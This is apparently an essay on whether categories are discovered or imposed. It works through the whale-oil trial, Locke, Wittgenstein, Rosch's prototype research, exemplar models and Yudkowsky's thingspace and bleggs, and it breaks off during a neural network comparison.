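# Concepts as clusters in thingspace: whether categories are discovered or imposed

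## What it means to ask whether a category is real

People sort animals into fish and mammals, bodies in the sky into planets and everything else, and oils into those that an inspector must test and those that can be sold untested. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether people find such groupings or make them, and psychologists, biologists and statisticians have since joined the debate. In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008), the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined "thingspace", a space with a dimension for every property a thing can have, so that each thing is a single point. On this picture, a good concept marks out a dense group of points. Whether that makes categories discoveries depends on what the question means, and people often use it to ask several things at once.

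A dolphin has fins and a streamlined body and never leaves the water, but it also breathes air, is warm-blooded and suckles its young. Two people can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether it is a fish. In 2021 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced half in jest that dolphins are fish, and Zack Davis answered at length in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* (2021).

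Two centuries earlier, a New York jury had to settle the same question about whales. According to *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, by the Historical Society of the New York Courts, state law required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil sold in New York, with a penalty of $25 for each uninspected barrel. Samuel Judd bought three uninspected barrels of whale oil. James Maurice, an inspector, sued for the penalty, and Judd pleaded that whale oil is not fish oil. Judd's expert witness, the naturalist Samuel Mitchill, testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". Maurice's lawyers appealed to common usage and scripture. The jury found for Maurice in 15 minutes. The legislature then passed a new act limited to fish liver oil, which the presiding judge took as a sign that the old one had covered whale oil.

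The jurors had to decide which animals a word covered, which they could do without doubting anything Mitchill told them about whale anatomy. A *category* is a group of things treated alike for some purpose, here the animals whose oil needs inspecting. A *concept* is what a mind uses to pick out a category and to draw inferences about its members. (Philosophers disagree over whether concepts are mental representations, abilities or abstract meanings, but the disagreement matters little here.) A *word* is only a label, and labels match categories poorly. The psychologist Gregory Murphy, interviewed in The MIT Press Reader's *How We Sort the World*, points out that English speakers use "bat" for both a flying mammal and a wooden club without supposing that the two are alike.

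The *extension* of a word or concept is everything it applies to. Its *intension* is the rule or description that picks those things out. In *Are Whales Fish?*, the philosopher of science John Dupré quotes two intensions for "fish" from the Oxford English Dictionary. The popular one is any animal living exclusively in the water, which includes dolphins, starfish and cuttlefish. The "scientific" one is a cold-blooded vertebrate with gills, which excludes all three. Most modern speakers would not call a starfish a fish, so the popular intension does not give the extension they use.

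One can choose a word's intension or its extension, but not both at once. Yudkowsky's *Extensions and Intensions* (2008) uses the planet Mars as an example. Someone may define Mars as a huge red rocky sphere with about a tenth of Earth's mass, or may point at a red light in the night sky and call that Mars. Astronomers then have to find out whether the description fits the light, because further definition can't settle the question. Similarly, a legislature can define "fish" to include whales, but its definition doesn't affect which animals have gills.

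### Definitions, joints and essences

On the classical view of concepts, an intension is a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) explains that, on this view, most concepts expressed by a single word are made up of simpler concepts that state necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if everything in the category meets it, and a set of conditions is sufficient if everything that meets them all is in the category. The standard example is *bachelor*, whose conditions are "unmarried" and "man". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* adds that the conditions must hold across possible worlds, which is why philosophers test definitions against imagined cases as well as actual ones.

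The view is economical because it explains three abilities with one short list of a concept's parts. A person learns the concept by putting the parts together, sorts things by checking them against each part, and uses the word to refer to whatever passes the check.

Dupré notes that some species of tuna keep their bodies as much as 20 degrees warmer than their surroundings, so they should not count as fish under the dictionary's scientific definition. The African lungfish *Protopterus* takes only about a tenth of its oxygen from the water through its gills, and Dupré doubts that its descendants would stop being fish if they lost their gills altogether. A defender of the definition could exclude the tuna, but almost anyone would amend the wording instead. To do that, a person must already have some idea of which animals are fish, apart from the definition.

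Even a watertight definition of "fish" would not settle whether its author had discovered a division or imposed one. The classic image for discovery comes from Plato's *Phaedrus* (in Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation), where Socrates praises the skill of dividing things by classes "where the natural joints are", without breaking any part as a bad carver would. He divides madness this way, as a body divides into left and right, until he finds a blameworthy kind of love on one side and a divine kind on the other. If kinds are like joints, which are in the carcass before anyone cuts it, a whole community can agree on a division and be wrong.

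The English philosopher John Locke, writing in 1689, thought that the kinds we sort things into are our own work. He was arguing against the Scholastics, the medieval and Renaissance heirs of Aristotle, who held that every natural thing has a "substantial form", an immaterial principle that both causes its properties and makes it a member of its species. Locke separated these two roles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Real Essence*. The *real essence* of a piece of gold is the inner constitution that makes it yellow and heavy, and Locke thought nobody knew what that was. The *nominal essence* is the abstract idea people attach to the name: a yellowish, heavy, malleable metal that dissolves in aqua regia (a mixture of acids), and so on. Only the nominal essence determines what counts as gold. Locke therefore kept the classical view that definitions state necessary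 and sufficient conditions, but he thought people set those conditions.

Locke granted that nature makes things alike. His best argument is that it makes them alike in so many ways that somebody has to select the few likenesses that will go into the meaning of a word. He also pointed to creatures that fit two species or none, which should not exist if nature cast each thing in a mold. But he did not think people could sort things however they liked. He remarked that nobody joins the voice of a sheep to the shape of a horse and expects to be understood when talking about real animals.

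An Aristotelian can reply that odd creatures may come from matter too poor to take the form properly, as stone is poor matter for a ship. If forms exist, they may also explain why some likenesses strike people as worth selecting. The encyclopedia's entry suggests that Locke's argument works better as a demand for evidence that nature comes already divided than as a refutation. For gold, chemists have since found something like the inner constitution that Locke thought out of reach, namely atoms with 79 protons, but this may not help with fish.

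### Six animals on a sheet of graph paper

Talk of joints and likenesses is vague until we specify how things are alike and by how much. A *feature* is one property used as a dimension for comparing things. For example, we can score an animal from 0 to 10 on how far its body is built for swimming, and again on how much care it gives each of its young. The scores here are invented and rough.

| Animal | Build for swimming | Care for each young |
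|---|---|---|
| Salmon | 9 | 1 |
| Tuna | 10 | 1 |
| Porpoise | 9 | 9 |
| Dolphin | 10 | 9 |
| Dog | 2 | 9 |
| Cow | 1 | 9 |

Each animal is now a point on the sheet, with swimming on the horizontal axis and care on the vertical axis. The salmon and tuna are at the bottom right, the porpoise and dolphin at the top right, and the dog and cow at the top left.

A *metric* is a rule that gives the distance between any two points, and so a measure of how unlike two things are. The familiar metric is the distance a ruler would measure on the paper, which for animals with scores (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) is √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²). The members of each pair are 1 apart, while animals from different pairs are at least 7 apart. A *cluster* is a group of points that lie close together, with a sparsely filled region between them and the others, so the three pairs on the sheet are three clusters.

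Six animals are only a sample. If someone scored every animal alive, the points would merge into a cloud, thick in some places and thin in others. A *probability distribution* describes such a cloud: for each region of the sheet, it gives the chance that an animal drawn at random falls there. Clusters then become peaks in the cloud, and gaps become the thin stretches between the peaks. (Drawn at random from what? A draw from all individual animals and a draw from a list of species would give clouds of very different shapes.)

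Changing the metric can change the groups, even when the animals' scores stay the same. On the original scale, the dolphin is exactly 8 from the tuna and 8 from the dog. If swimming counts double, the dog moves out to 16 while the tuna stays at 8, so anyone who wants two groups will put the dolphin with the tuna. If care counts double instead, the tuna moves out to 16 while the dog stays at 8, and the dolphin belongs with the dog. Larger changes to the weights break up even the pairs. If swimming counts ten times as much, the salmon is 10 from the tuna but only 8 from the porpoise. If care is dropped as a feature, the dolphin and the tuna become the same point.

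### Three questions

Arguments about whether a category is "real" tend to run together three questions that the sheet of graph paper keeps apart.

1. Are things unevenly distributed, with gaps between groups?
2. Does the world or the observer fix the features and the metric?
3. Once both are fixed, how much freedom is left in placing a word's boundary?

Locke also wrote that the visible world has "no chasms or gaps", and he listed flying fish, water birds and seals as links in a continuous series. His argument from abundance does not depend on this claim, because people in a world with wide gaps everywhere would still have to choose which likenesses to compare. A gap in one place also does not guarantee a gap elsewhere. Adult human heights, for instance, vary continuously from short to tall, yet "tall" is a useful word.

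Someone can consistently hold that the world determines the gaps between clusters while the observer chooses which features matter, just as people can choose which two towns to measure between without choosing the distance. A harbor official who cares about what swims into nets and a zoologist who cares about how animals rear their young would weight the two features differently, and so sort the dolphin differently. But neither of them created the gaps in the data, and either could make a factual mistake, such as scoring the porpoise as a poor swimmer.

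Dupré takes a position of this sort, arguing that everyday kinds may be "just as objectively real" as the biologist's, only "differently motivated". Botanists have found no good reason to group together all the plants that cooks call onions, but there are presumably objective facts about which plants suit a stew. In *What are the true clusters?* (2015), the statistician Christian Hennig reaches a similar view from cluster analysis, the use of algorithms to find groups in data. He reports that researchers have no agreed definition of a cluster, and that most papers proposing a new method never say in general terms what the "true" clusters are. Some researchers have what he calls realist aims (to find a structure that is there) and others constructive aims (to split the data for some practical end). Even the realists cannot rely on the data alone. Male and female is a meaningful division of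 human beings, but it may not show up in the answers to an attitude survey, and the same set of objects can usually be divided into real categories in many ways.

When Murphy said in the interview that "the world isn't pre-divided into nice categories", he may have meant that there are no gaps between clusters, or that the world doesn't determine which features we should look at. The second reading fits better with his further comment that there are many valid ways to divide things up and that people must work out which are useful.

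The opposite pair of answers is also possible. Physics provides a natural measure for pure spectral light, its wavelength, and the visible wavelengths are continuous. In this case the world arguably determines the relevant feature but provides no natural boundary. Others think the world determines the relevant features for animals too, for instance because shared ancestry explains so many of the others, which is roughly why Davis defends the narrower sense of "fish".

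How freely the boundary can be placed depends heavily on the gaps between points. Suppose both sides have agreed to use swimming alone. A line between swimmers and walkers can go anywhere above the dog's 2 and below the porpoise's 9, and all those lines sort the six animals identically. They are different intensions with the same extension, though adding a seal could make their extensions differ. Where points are close together, a small shift matters more, so moving the threshold for "tall" by a centimeter changes the category of a great many people.

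A researcher also has to specify how much separation between clusters is enough. The sheet has three clusters at one scale and two at a coarser one, and Hennig notes that biologists likewise find groupings above and below the species. The clustering method also has to suit the data. The popular algorithm k-means, for example, penalizes large distances within a cluster, so it is a bad choice for a species whose members vary greatly in size.

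Even then, speakers may apply the word differently. Murphy observes that a law can set how much peanut a product must contain to be sold as peanut butter, while shoppers go on using a looser category. Dupré thinks usage decides what counts as a fish. In his view, whales were fish when people called them fish, and they are not fish now because almost no educated speaker calls them that. He regards the change as a muddle, caused by the belief that scientists had discovered what a fish is.

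## Family resemblance and prototypes

If usage decides what counts as a fish, as Dupré holds, then speakers somehow agree on what a word covers even though few of them could define it. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein took up this puzzle in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). An imagined critic complains that he has described many kinds of language without saying what makes them all language. Wittgenstein answers that they have no one thing in common, and he uses games to show how one word can cover such a collection.

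Board games have many features in common. Card games share some of these, lack others, and have common features of their own, and the same is true when we compare card games with ball games. Patience has no opponent. A child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis both take skill, but hardly the same skill. Wittgenstein finds "a complicated network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing". He calls these *family resemblances*, because relatives share build, eye color and gait in the same patchy way. Similarly, a thread is strong because many fibers overlap, though no single fiber runs its whole length.

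He also denies that the word "game" has a boundary to discover. Anyone can draw one for a special purpose, much as the New York legislature did for fish oil, but people already used the word perfectly well without one. Similarly, someone who points and says "Stand roughly there" has given a usable instruction without drawing a line on the ground.

This is a good argument against the claim that a word needs necessary and sufficient conditions to work, but it doesn't prove that games have no definition. The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game, roughly, as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer, for example, could just carry the ball to the hole. McGinn accepts Suits's definition in *Family Resemblance*, though ring-a-ring-a-roses fits it awkwardly.

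We can learn even less about the world from this argument. Overlapping likenesses can link very different things: a tennis match is like a tennis lesson, which is like a driving lesson, which is like driving to work. If overlap were enough to make something a game, driving to work would be one. The chain stops only if there is a gap somewhere, and Wittgenstein never claims that there is one around games. McGinn adds that families are an odd comparison. Relatives look alike because they share genes, and an unrelated lookalike isn't part of the family, but nothing comparable explains the likenesses among games. So two categories could have the same patchy overlap even if only one of them had a common cause behind it.

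### Counting shared attributes

Wittgenstein told his readers to look, and the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis, at Berkeley, were the first to do so systematically for everyday categories. They wanted to explain *typicality*, which is how good an example of its category people judge a thing to be. For instance, people agree that a chair is a better example of furniture than a radio. Rosch and Mervis call a category's best examples its *prototypes*, though other psychologists use the word for the category's average member. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) proposed that an item is typical to the extent that it shares attributes with other members of its category.

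In their first experiment, Rosch and Mervis took 20 items from each of six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list its attributes, with 20 students for each item. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false and added ones that plainly applied to an item but that nobody had listed for it. Each attribute's weight was the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights.

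A small invented example with four of Wittgenstein's games shows how the score works. The number after each attribute is its weight.

| Game | Attributes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poker | opponent (3), played at a table (3), cards (2) | 8 |
| Chess | opponent (3), played at a table (3), board (1) | 7 |
| Patience | played at a table (3), cards (2), played alone (1) | 6 |
| Tennis | opponent (3), ball (1), running (1) | 5 |

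No attribute belongs to all four games, and tennis and patience share none, but poker is still the central case and tennis the marginal one.

Rosch and Mervis ranked the real items by this score and compared the ranking with typicality ratings that Rosch had collected earlier. The rank correlations ran from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Four of the six categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 items, and the other two had none. The one for fruit, "you eat it", also applies to many things that aren't fruit. But the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. People may insist that vehicles must share a definition because they think of cars and trucks, which have a lot in common, and forget about elevators and skates.

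These are correlations, and the students had known the categories since childhood, so Rosch and Mervis also invented categories of letter strings, such as JXPHM, XPHMQ and PHMQB, and controlled how many letters each string shared with the others in its category. In sets like this one, students averaged 2.8 errors on the strings with the most overlap and 5.5 on those with the least. After practice, they also recognized the high-overlap strings faster and ranked them as more typical. In another experiment, strings that shared letters with a rival category were harder to learn and seemed less typical. Overlap can therefore produce typicality, at least in a laboratory.

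But the score depends heavily on which items are on the list. If squash (opponent, ball, running) replaces poker in the table above, tennis moves from last place to joint first, with 7 points. Rosch and Mervis chose their 20 items to cover the full range from good examples to bad ones, which was sensible for testing a correlation. But the scores therefore describe those lists, and a different sample of furniture might have had a different center.

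### Bundles of attributes

In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), Rosch gives two reasons why people have these categories. People want the most information for the least mental effort, and the attributes they perceive come in bundles. Things with wings, for example, are much more likely to have feathers than fur. Someone who groups feathered, winged things together can therefore see one attribute and predict several others. If every combination of attributes were equally common, no grouping would be more informative than another.

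Some levels of grouping also carry more information than others. The same object is a kitchen chair, a chair and a piece of furniture, and people nearly always call it a chair. "Chair" is at what Rosch calls the *basic level*, the most inclusive level at which members still have many attributes in common. Pieces of furniture have very few attributes in common, while kitchen chairs have many but share most of them with living-room chairs.

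Rosch puts this in terms of *cue validity*, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has some attribute. A category's total cue validity is the sum over all its attributes, and she holds that it is highest at the basic level. Gregory Murphy pointed out a problem with this in 1982. Every chair is a piece of furniture, so no single attribute can make it more probable that a thing is a chair than that it is furniture. Chairs have a higher total only because they have more shared attributes to add up, so the result depends on how one counts attributes.

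The case for a basic level rests on experiments and doesn't depend on that formula. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and others, 1976) reported that people listed many more common attributes for chairs than for furniture, but not significantly more for kitchen chairs than for chairs. People also described much the same body movements for sitting on any chair. The outlines of two cars overlapped far more than those of a car and a motorcycle, and people could recognize an object from the averaged outline of several members of its basic category.

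Following anthropologists who had studied how people name plants and animals, the researchers expected the basic level for living things to be that of oak or maple, but for their students it was that of tree, bird and fish. Rosch attributed this to the students not knowing enough about trees to have noticed the attributes that separate oaks from maples. This is plausible, but it means the level at which the world seems to divide into categories depends partly on what the observer has learned about it.

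### Averages and stored examples

Psychologists have proposed two main mechanisms for how people decide what an unfamiliar animal is, and the two can give different answers for the same animal.

On the prototype view, a person classifies an animal by comparing it with the average of each category. The classic evidence comes from a 1968 experiment by Michael Posner and Steven Keele. They drew a few patterns of dots and made distorted copies of each by shifting the dots. People learned to sort the copies without seeing the originals. When later tested, they sorted the originals more accurately than other new patterns, as if they had averaged the copies.

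The second explanation comes from *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978), which proposed that people judge a new item entirely from their memories of particular examples, without averaging them. The item reminds them of similar examples, and they choose the category whose examples resemble it most in total. On this account, people classify an original dot pattern well because it resembles all of its distorted copies.

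Robert Nosofsky turned this into a general formula. The similarity between two items is

s = e^(−cd)

where d is the distance between them and c is a positive number that sets how quickly similarity fades. Similarity is 1 when the distance is zero and falls toward nothing as the distance grows, so near neighbors count for far more than distant ones. To get the probability that a person puts an item in a category, add up its similarities to the stored members of that category and divide by the total for all categories. The distance can also give more weight to the features a person attends to.

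A juror in the whale-oil case might know only the six animals on the sheet of graph paper. He has filed the salmon and tuna under fish, and the porpoise, dolphin, dog and cow under mammals. He then meets a whale. He gives it 10 for swimming but only 6 for care, because he has never watched a whale with its calf.

If he compares averages, he will call the whale a fish. The average fish is at (9.5, 1) and the average mammal at (5.5, 9), so the whale at (10, 6) is about 5.0 from the fish and 5.4 from the mammal. If he compares examples, with c set at 1, he gets this:

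| Stored example | Filed under | Distance from whale | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon | fish | 5.10 | 0.0061 |
| Tuna | fish | 5.00 | 0.0067 |
| Porpoise | mammal | 3.16 | 0.0423 |
| Dolphin | mammal | 3.00 | 0.0498 |
| Dog | mammal | 8.54 | 0.0002 |
| Cow | mammal | 9.49 | 0.0001 |

The similarities come to 0.0128 for fish and 0.0924 for mammals, so the model gives an 88% chance that he will call the whale a mammal.

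The two methods disagree because his mammals form two separate clusters, and their average falls in the empty space between dolphins and dogs. The example-based method needs only a near neighbor, so it also works for categories with several clusters or a curved boundary. A person who compares ordinary distances to two averages always gets a straight boundary halfway between them. Two people can therefore learn different boundaries from the same labeled points if they use different methods.

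People probably categorize using both stored examples and averages. Medin and Schaffer ran four experiments that favored stored examples. Dozens of later studies, however, reused one small set of artificial categories, with so few items that people could easily memorize them. In the 1990s, J. David Smith and John Paul Minda found that averages explained people's choices better early in learning and with larger, more distinct categories.

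Typicality ratings can't settle how people represent categories. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* (1988), Nosofsky explored typicality as an item's summed similarity to stored examples, with no stored average. Rosch had already called talk of a prototype "a convenient grammatical fiction" for what are really judgments of degree. She thought the findings ruled out some theories, such as one in which people confirm good and bad examples of a category equally fast, but did not establish any single theory.

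### Odd numbers and pet fish

People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is (Yudkowsky uses this finding in an essay on Read the Sequences). This doesn't show that "bird" lacks a definition, because people also treat some members of well-defined categories as better examples than others. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) tested categories that have definitions, including odd numbers, even numbers and plane geometry figures. People gave graded ratings to these, as they did to fruit and vehicles, and confirmed the better examples faster. Educated adults will say, for instance, that 400 is a better even number than 798. In a third experiment, people first said that being an odd number is not a matter of degree, but they still gave odd numbers graded ratings.

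This destroys the inference from graded ratings to a missing definition. Armstrong and colleagues considered a dual theory, on which a concept has a core that fixes what belongs and a separate procedure for quick identification. Gray hair is a fair way to spot a grandmother in a crowd, but a grandmother is the mother of a parent whatever her hair looks like. If that is right, typicality belongs to the spotting, and a defender of the classical view can keep the definition in the core. (They did not adopt that view themselves, and went on to argue that lists of features are too poor to describe concepts in general.)

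A prototype theorist can answer that people waver over whether some things are fruit, but not over whether 447 is odd. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, in *Natural categories* (1978), asked 30 students to judge whether an item belonged to a category for 540 pairs, and then asked them again in a second session. On items of middling typicality, such as whether a pumpkin is a fruit, the students disagreed with one another and often with their own earlier answers. So ratings of how good an example is are weak evidence about definitions, but hesitation over what belongs in a category is evidence that people have no sharp definition of it in their heads. The category could still have a definition that they don't know, as Locke thought gold did.

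Another difficulty arises when people combine concepts. In 1981 Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith considered the guppy, which is a middling example of a pet and of a fish but an excellent example of a pet fish. Fuzzy set theory, then the standard mathematics of graded categories, made a thing's membership in a combination equal to the lower of its two separate memberships. A guppy that scores 0.70 as a pet and 0.80 as a fish would therefore score 0.70 as a pet fish, but intuitively its score should be above 0.80. The objection matters because people understand new phrases all the time, presumably by combining what they know about the words.

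Osherson and Smith later proposed a repair with colleagues in *Combining Prototypes* (1988). Their model treats a prototype as a set of weighted attributes. An adjective such as "red" changes one part of the prototype for "apple" by setting the color to red and making color count for more. This works reasonably well for red apples, but Jerry Fodor had argued that many combinations have no prototype at all. For example, there is no typical grandmother most of whose grandchildren married dentists, yet anyone can understand the description. Osherson, Smith and their colleagues replied that they were concerned only with combinations that do have prototypes, and granted that a concept is more than its prototype.

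The geometry offers a simpler explanation of pet fish. Most pets are furry and live loose in the house, and most fish are wild, so pet fish lie toward the edge of both groups. The middle of that overlap need not be near the middle of either group. People who have seen a few pet fish know what a typical one is like without having to work it out from the two categories. This preserves the idea that typicality depends on how the points are arranged, but it doesn't explain how people understand "pet octopus" if they have never seen one.

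### Which likenesses count

The most damaging criticism is that similarity doesn't explain how people group things. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin (who had earlier proposed the example-based model) made this criticism in 1985, using Locke's argument from abundance. A plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than a ton, both exist on Earth and neither can hear. Murphy and Medin thought that people rule out such likenesses with their theories, meaning their rough beliefs about how things work and what causes what. If a guest at a party jumps into the pool fully dressed, others may decide he is drunk because that would explain what he did, even though they probably don't have "jumps into pools" on a mental list of attributes of drunk people.

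Lance Rips found something similar in 1989. He asked people about a round object whose size lay between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they could imagine. They tended to say that it was more like a quarter but more likely to be a pizza, since mints make quarters to a fixed size and cooks can make a pizza any size they please. If similarity alone decided categories, the two answers should agree. (When Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994, the answers came apart mainly when people had to think aloud, so quick everyday sorting may rely more on similarity than Rips's result suggests.)

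Rosch and Mervis faced the same abundance of likenesses, but their students had selected the relevant attributes before the researchers counted them. No student wrote, for example, that a sofa weighs less than the moon. The score depends on that selection and doesn't explain it.

Defenders of similarity have a decent reply. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories*, reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data and found that people were generally more likely to accept an item as a member the more typical it was. There were systematic exceptions, but similarity explained most of the pattern. People also learn that feathers go with wings without being able to explain why. One can therefore let theories set the weights on the features and let the weighted similarity determine membership. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*,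 discuss a more general compromise, on which concepts have several kinds of structure that serve different purposes. But letting theories set the weights concedes Murphy and Medin's main point, since the weights now play the role the theories were supposed to play, and similarity can't supply them.

### From minds to the world

Many psychologists took Rosch's results as evidence about the world as well as the mind. In *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, Tversky and Hemenway recall that people once thought groupings were arbitrary and conventional, and they cite her work among the research that has since tied categories to structure in the perceived world. Rosch insisted that she was describing the world as a knower perceives it, and that a dog, with its better nose, would find different bundles of attributes.

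She also became less sure of the attributes themselves. At first she thought they existed in the world, so that people could overlook the link between wings and feathers but not invent it. Then she looked again at the attributes her students had listed. They gave "seat" as an attribute of chairs, but nobody could pick out a seat without already knowing what a chair is. They called pianos large, which they are compared with other furniture but not with buildings. They said that you eat on a table, which is a fact about people as much as about tables. If people choose attributes partly to make their categories look distinct, those attributes will fall into neat bundles, and the high correlations between them are less impressive than they seem.

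American students who share a language could agree on typicality because they have all noticed the same gaps between clusters, or because they all learned the same words, so their agreement doesn't settle whether categories are discovered or imposed. They also agree less than the averages suggest. Lawrence Barsalou reported in 1987 that average typicality ratings were very stable, with a reliability above 0.90, but two individuals' ratings typically correlated at only 0.3 to 0.6.

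A psychologist who studies "fish" by asking people about the category is studying what people believe about fish. In *Concepts in Human Adults*, Hampton describes asking a sample of adults everything they know about cats and taking whatever most of them mention as the "folk" concept. Hampton notes elsewhere that the concepts of fish and bird in such research are the average person's, not the biologist's. A community could have a graded, highly reliable concept of witches even though witches don't exist. Asking scientists may not settle the question either. Murphy told The MIT Press Reader that he once hoped science would supply the answers, at least for some categories, but found that many scientific categories had the same trouble with definitions.

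Still, people's judgments can be useful evidence of structure in the world if they have been tested on material whose structure is known. Rosch and Mervis ran such a test with letter strings. They knew which strings overlapped because they had built them, and students who had never seen the strings picked up the pattern. So when people find structure among birds, it is reasonable to suspect that the structure is there, though people who judge five-letter strings correctly may still misjudge birds. Checking this would require measuring birds without relying on people's ideas of what a bird is. Rosch's work with outlines came closest, since a computer measured how much the outlines of two cars overlapped. But people had chosen the pictures and had already sorted them into cars and motorcycles.

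## Yudkowsky's thingspace: concepts as dense regions

Yudkowsky's thingspace is a picture of what a researcher would find if she measured everything there is and looked for places where the measurements bunch together. Nobody could carry out such a survey, but in principle it could show whether birds form a group without her having to ask anyone what a bird is. Yudkowsky presented the idea in *A Human's Guide to Words*, a series of short online essays from early 2008.

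*The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* begins with colors. Blue looks closer to blue-green than to red, but it is hard to say by how much. If we write each color as amounts of red, green and blue light, then blue is (0, 0, 5), blue-green is (0, 3, 2) and red is (5, 0, 0). The straight-line distance from blue is then 4.2 to blue-green and 7.1 to red.

A robin can also be represented as a point, with coordinates for its mass (about 70 grams), volume, top speed, shape and every base of its DNA. Yudkowsky gives a dimension to every distinct characteristic, even redundant ones such as mass, volume and density together, so the point holds all the information in the bird. Some patterns are easier to see this way than by picturing robins on a lawn. For instance, if we plot robins by mass and volume, the points fall close to a line.

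Next he places every bird in the world in the space, with distances that match human judgments of similarity as closely as possible. Robins, sparrows, canaries and pigeons form many tight clusters near the center. Eagles and falcons are close by, penguins, chickens and ostriches are farther out, and Abraham Lincoln is "a few megaparsecs away". Together the birds look like a cluster of galaxies with some outliers.

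These points are the extension of "bird". Yudkowsky pictures the intension as a glow over the same space, bright among the robins, dimmer over the penguins and absent at Lincoln. This matches the prototype view, with brightness representing typicality. He adds that the birds were already clustered when people observed them and then formed a concept whose glow roughly covers the cluster. On this account, people make concepts that fit clusters they didn't make.

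For Yudkowsky, a definition only needs to lead a listener to the right cluster. "Feathered flying things" does this for birds even though it leaves out penguins, and he thinks that someone who brings up penguins is usually nitpicking. As with Wittgenstein's games, the members of a cluster may share no defining set of features, so anyone who writes a short definition should expect exceptions. People already accept such exceptions. If Fred has lost a finger, they still call him a human, with nine fingers.

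Yudkowsky's use of Fred against Aristotle is unfair, because an Aristotelian would never have made ten fingers part of what it is to be human. Birds are also an odd example, because every living species of bird has feathers and no other living animal does. His other example, mothers, works better. In the central case, a mother conceives, gives birth to and raises a child. Egg donors, surrogates and adoptive mothers each do only part of this, but people call them all mothers of some sort.

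### Counting in bits

A dense region isn't yet a reason to have a word. Yudkowsky gives the reason in *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* (2008), using information theory. The *entropy* of a variable is, roughly, the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes to find out its value. If the variable has value i with probability pᵢ, its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

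Suppose X has eight equally likely states and Y has four. It takes three questions to find out X and two to find out Y, so their entropies are 3 bits and 2 bits. If they are unrelated, finding out both takes five questions. But suppose we know that X and Y are either both odd or both even. If three questions reveal that X is 5, then Y must be 1 or 3, and one more question settles it. Only 16 of the 32 combinations are possible, so the joint entropy is 4 bits. The *mutual information* is the saving:

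I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 bit

Learning Y cuts the possibilities for X from eight to four, and learning X cuts those for Y from four to two. Both are halved, and the reduction in uncertainty is always the same in both directions. It is zero exactly when the probability of every combination of X and Y is the product of their separate probabilities. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, two states with probabilities of 1/4 and 3/8 would occur together 6 times in 64 if they were independent, but they occur together 8 times in 64, so each is evidence for the other.

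Yudkowsky applies this to an invented word, "wiggin", which means a person with green eyes and black hair. An efficient code gives shorter names to more common things, so something with probability p gets a name about log₂(1/p) bits long. Suppose, using made-up figures, that one person in eight has green eyes and one in eight has black hair. Each description then takes 3 bits. If the two traits are unrelated, one person in 64 has both, and an efficient name for such people takes 6 bits, the same as mentioning the two traits separately. If one person in 16 has both, the name takes only 4 bits. The word saves effort exactly when the traits are evidence for each other, as they are in this second case, where half of all green-eyed people have black hair and a listener who hears about the eyes can also make a decent guess about the hair.

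Even if green eyes and black hair coincide only as often as chance predicts, the word "wiggin" could still be useful if people with both traits share something else, such as a taste for ketchup. If the traits neither coincide more often than chance predicts nor indicate anything else, Yudkowsky calls the word "a lie", because coining a word implies that it will help other people make inferences, and this one won't. He concludes that we carve reality at its joints by drawing boundaries around regions of thingspace where the probability density is unusually high.

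One commenter on the essay pointed out that the best possible language would not simply minimize average message length, because some rare messages are urgent, such as those about tigers. So how often things occur can't be the only consideration in choosing which things to name.

### Bleggs and rubes

In *Disguised Queries* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a factory worker who sorts objects from a conveyor belt. Blue egg-shaped objects are "bleggs" and red cubes are "rubes". The worker soon notices that bleggs are also furred, flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. When a furred purple egg arrives, he has no real doubt that it is an oddly colored blegg, even though it doesn't meet the official definition.

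Then his supervisor mentions that bleggs contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium, which is why the factory wants them sorted. The worker might decide that a blegg is an object that contains vanadium. But about 2% of objects that look like perfect bleggs contain palladium. Almost all bleggs glow faintly in the dark, and the ones with palladium glow as often as the rest.

Yudkowsky thinks many disputes over words hide some other question. Suppose a worker finds a palladium object that looks like a blegg. He should treat it as a rube when choosing a bin for it and as a blegg when predicting whether it will glow. Once he knows both answers, he doesn't need to ask whether it is a blegg. Similarly, people who argue about whether atheism is a religion often care about whether atheists reason any better than believers do. No dictionary can settle that because, as Yudkowsky puts it, "the points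 in thingspace don't move around when we redraw a boundary."

Yudkowsky also compared two simple neural networks that could predict an object's hidden features from its visible ones. Both have a unit for each of five features: color, shape, texture, glow and interior. In the first network, every pair of units is joined by a link that grows stronger when the two features occur together. If we switch on the units for egg shape and fur, activity spreads through the links until the units for glow and vanadium also turn on, even though no unit stands for "blegg". But five features need 10 links, and a hundred would need 4,950. The network may also take a long time to settle, and it can count the same evidence twice, since signs of a glow strengthen the case for vanadium, which then strengthens the case for a glow.

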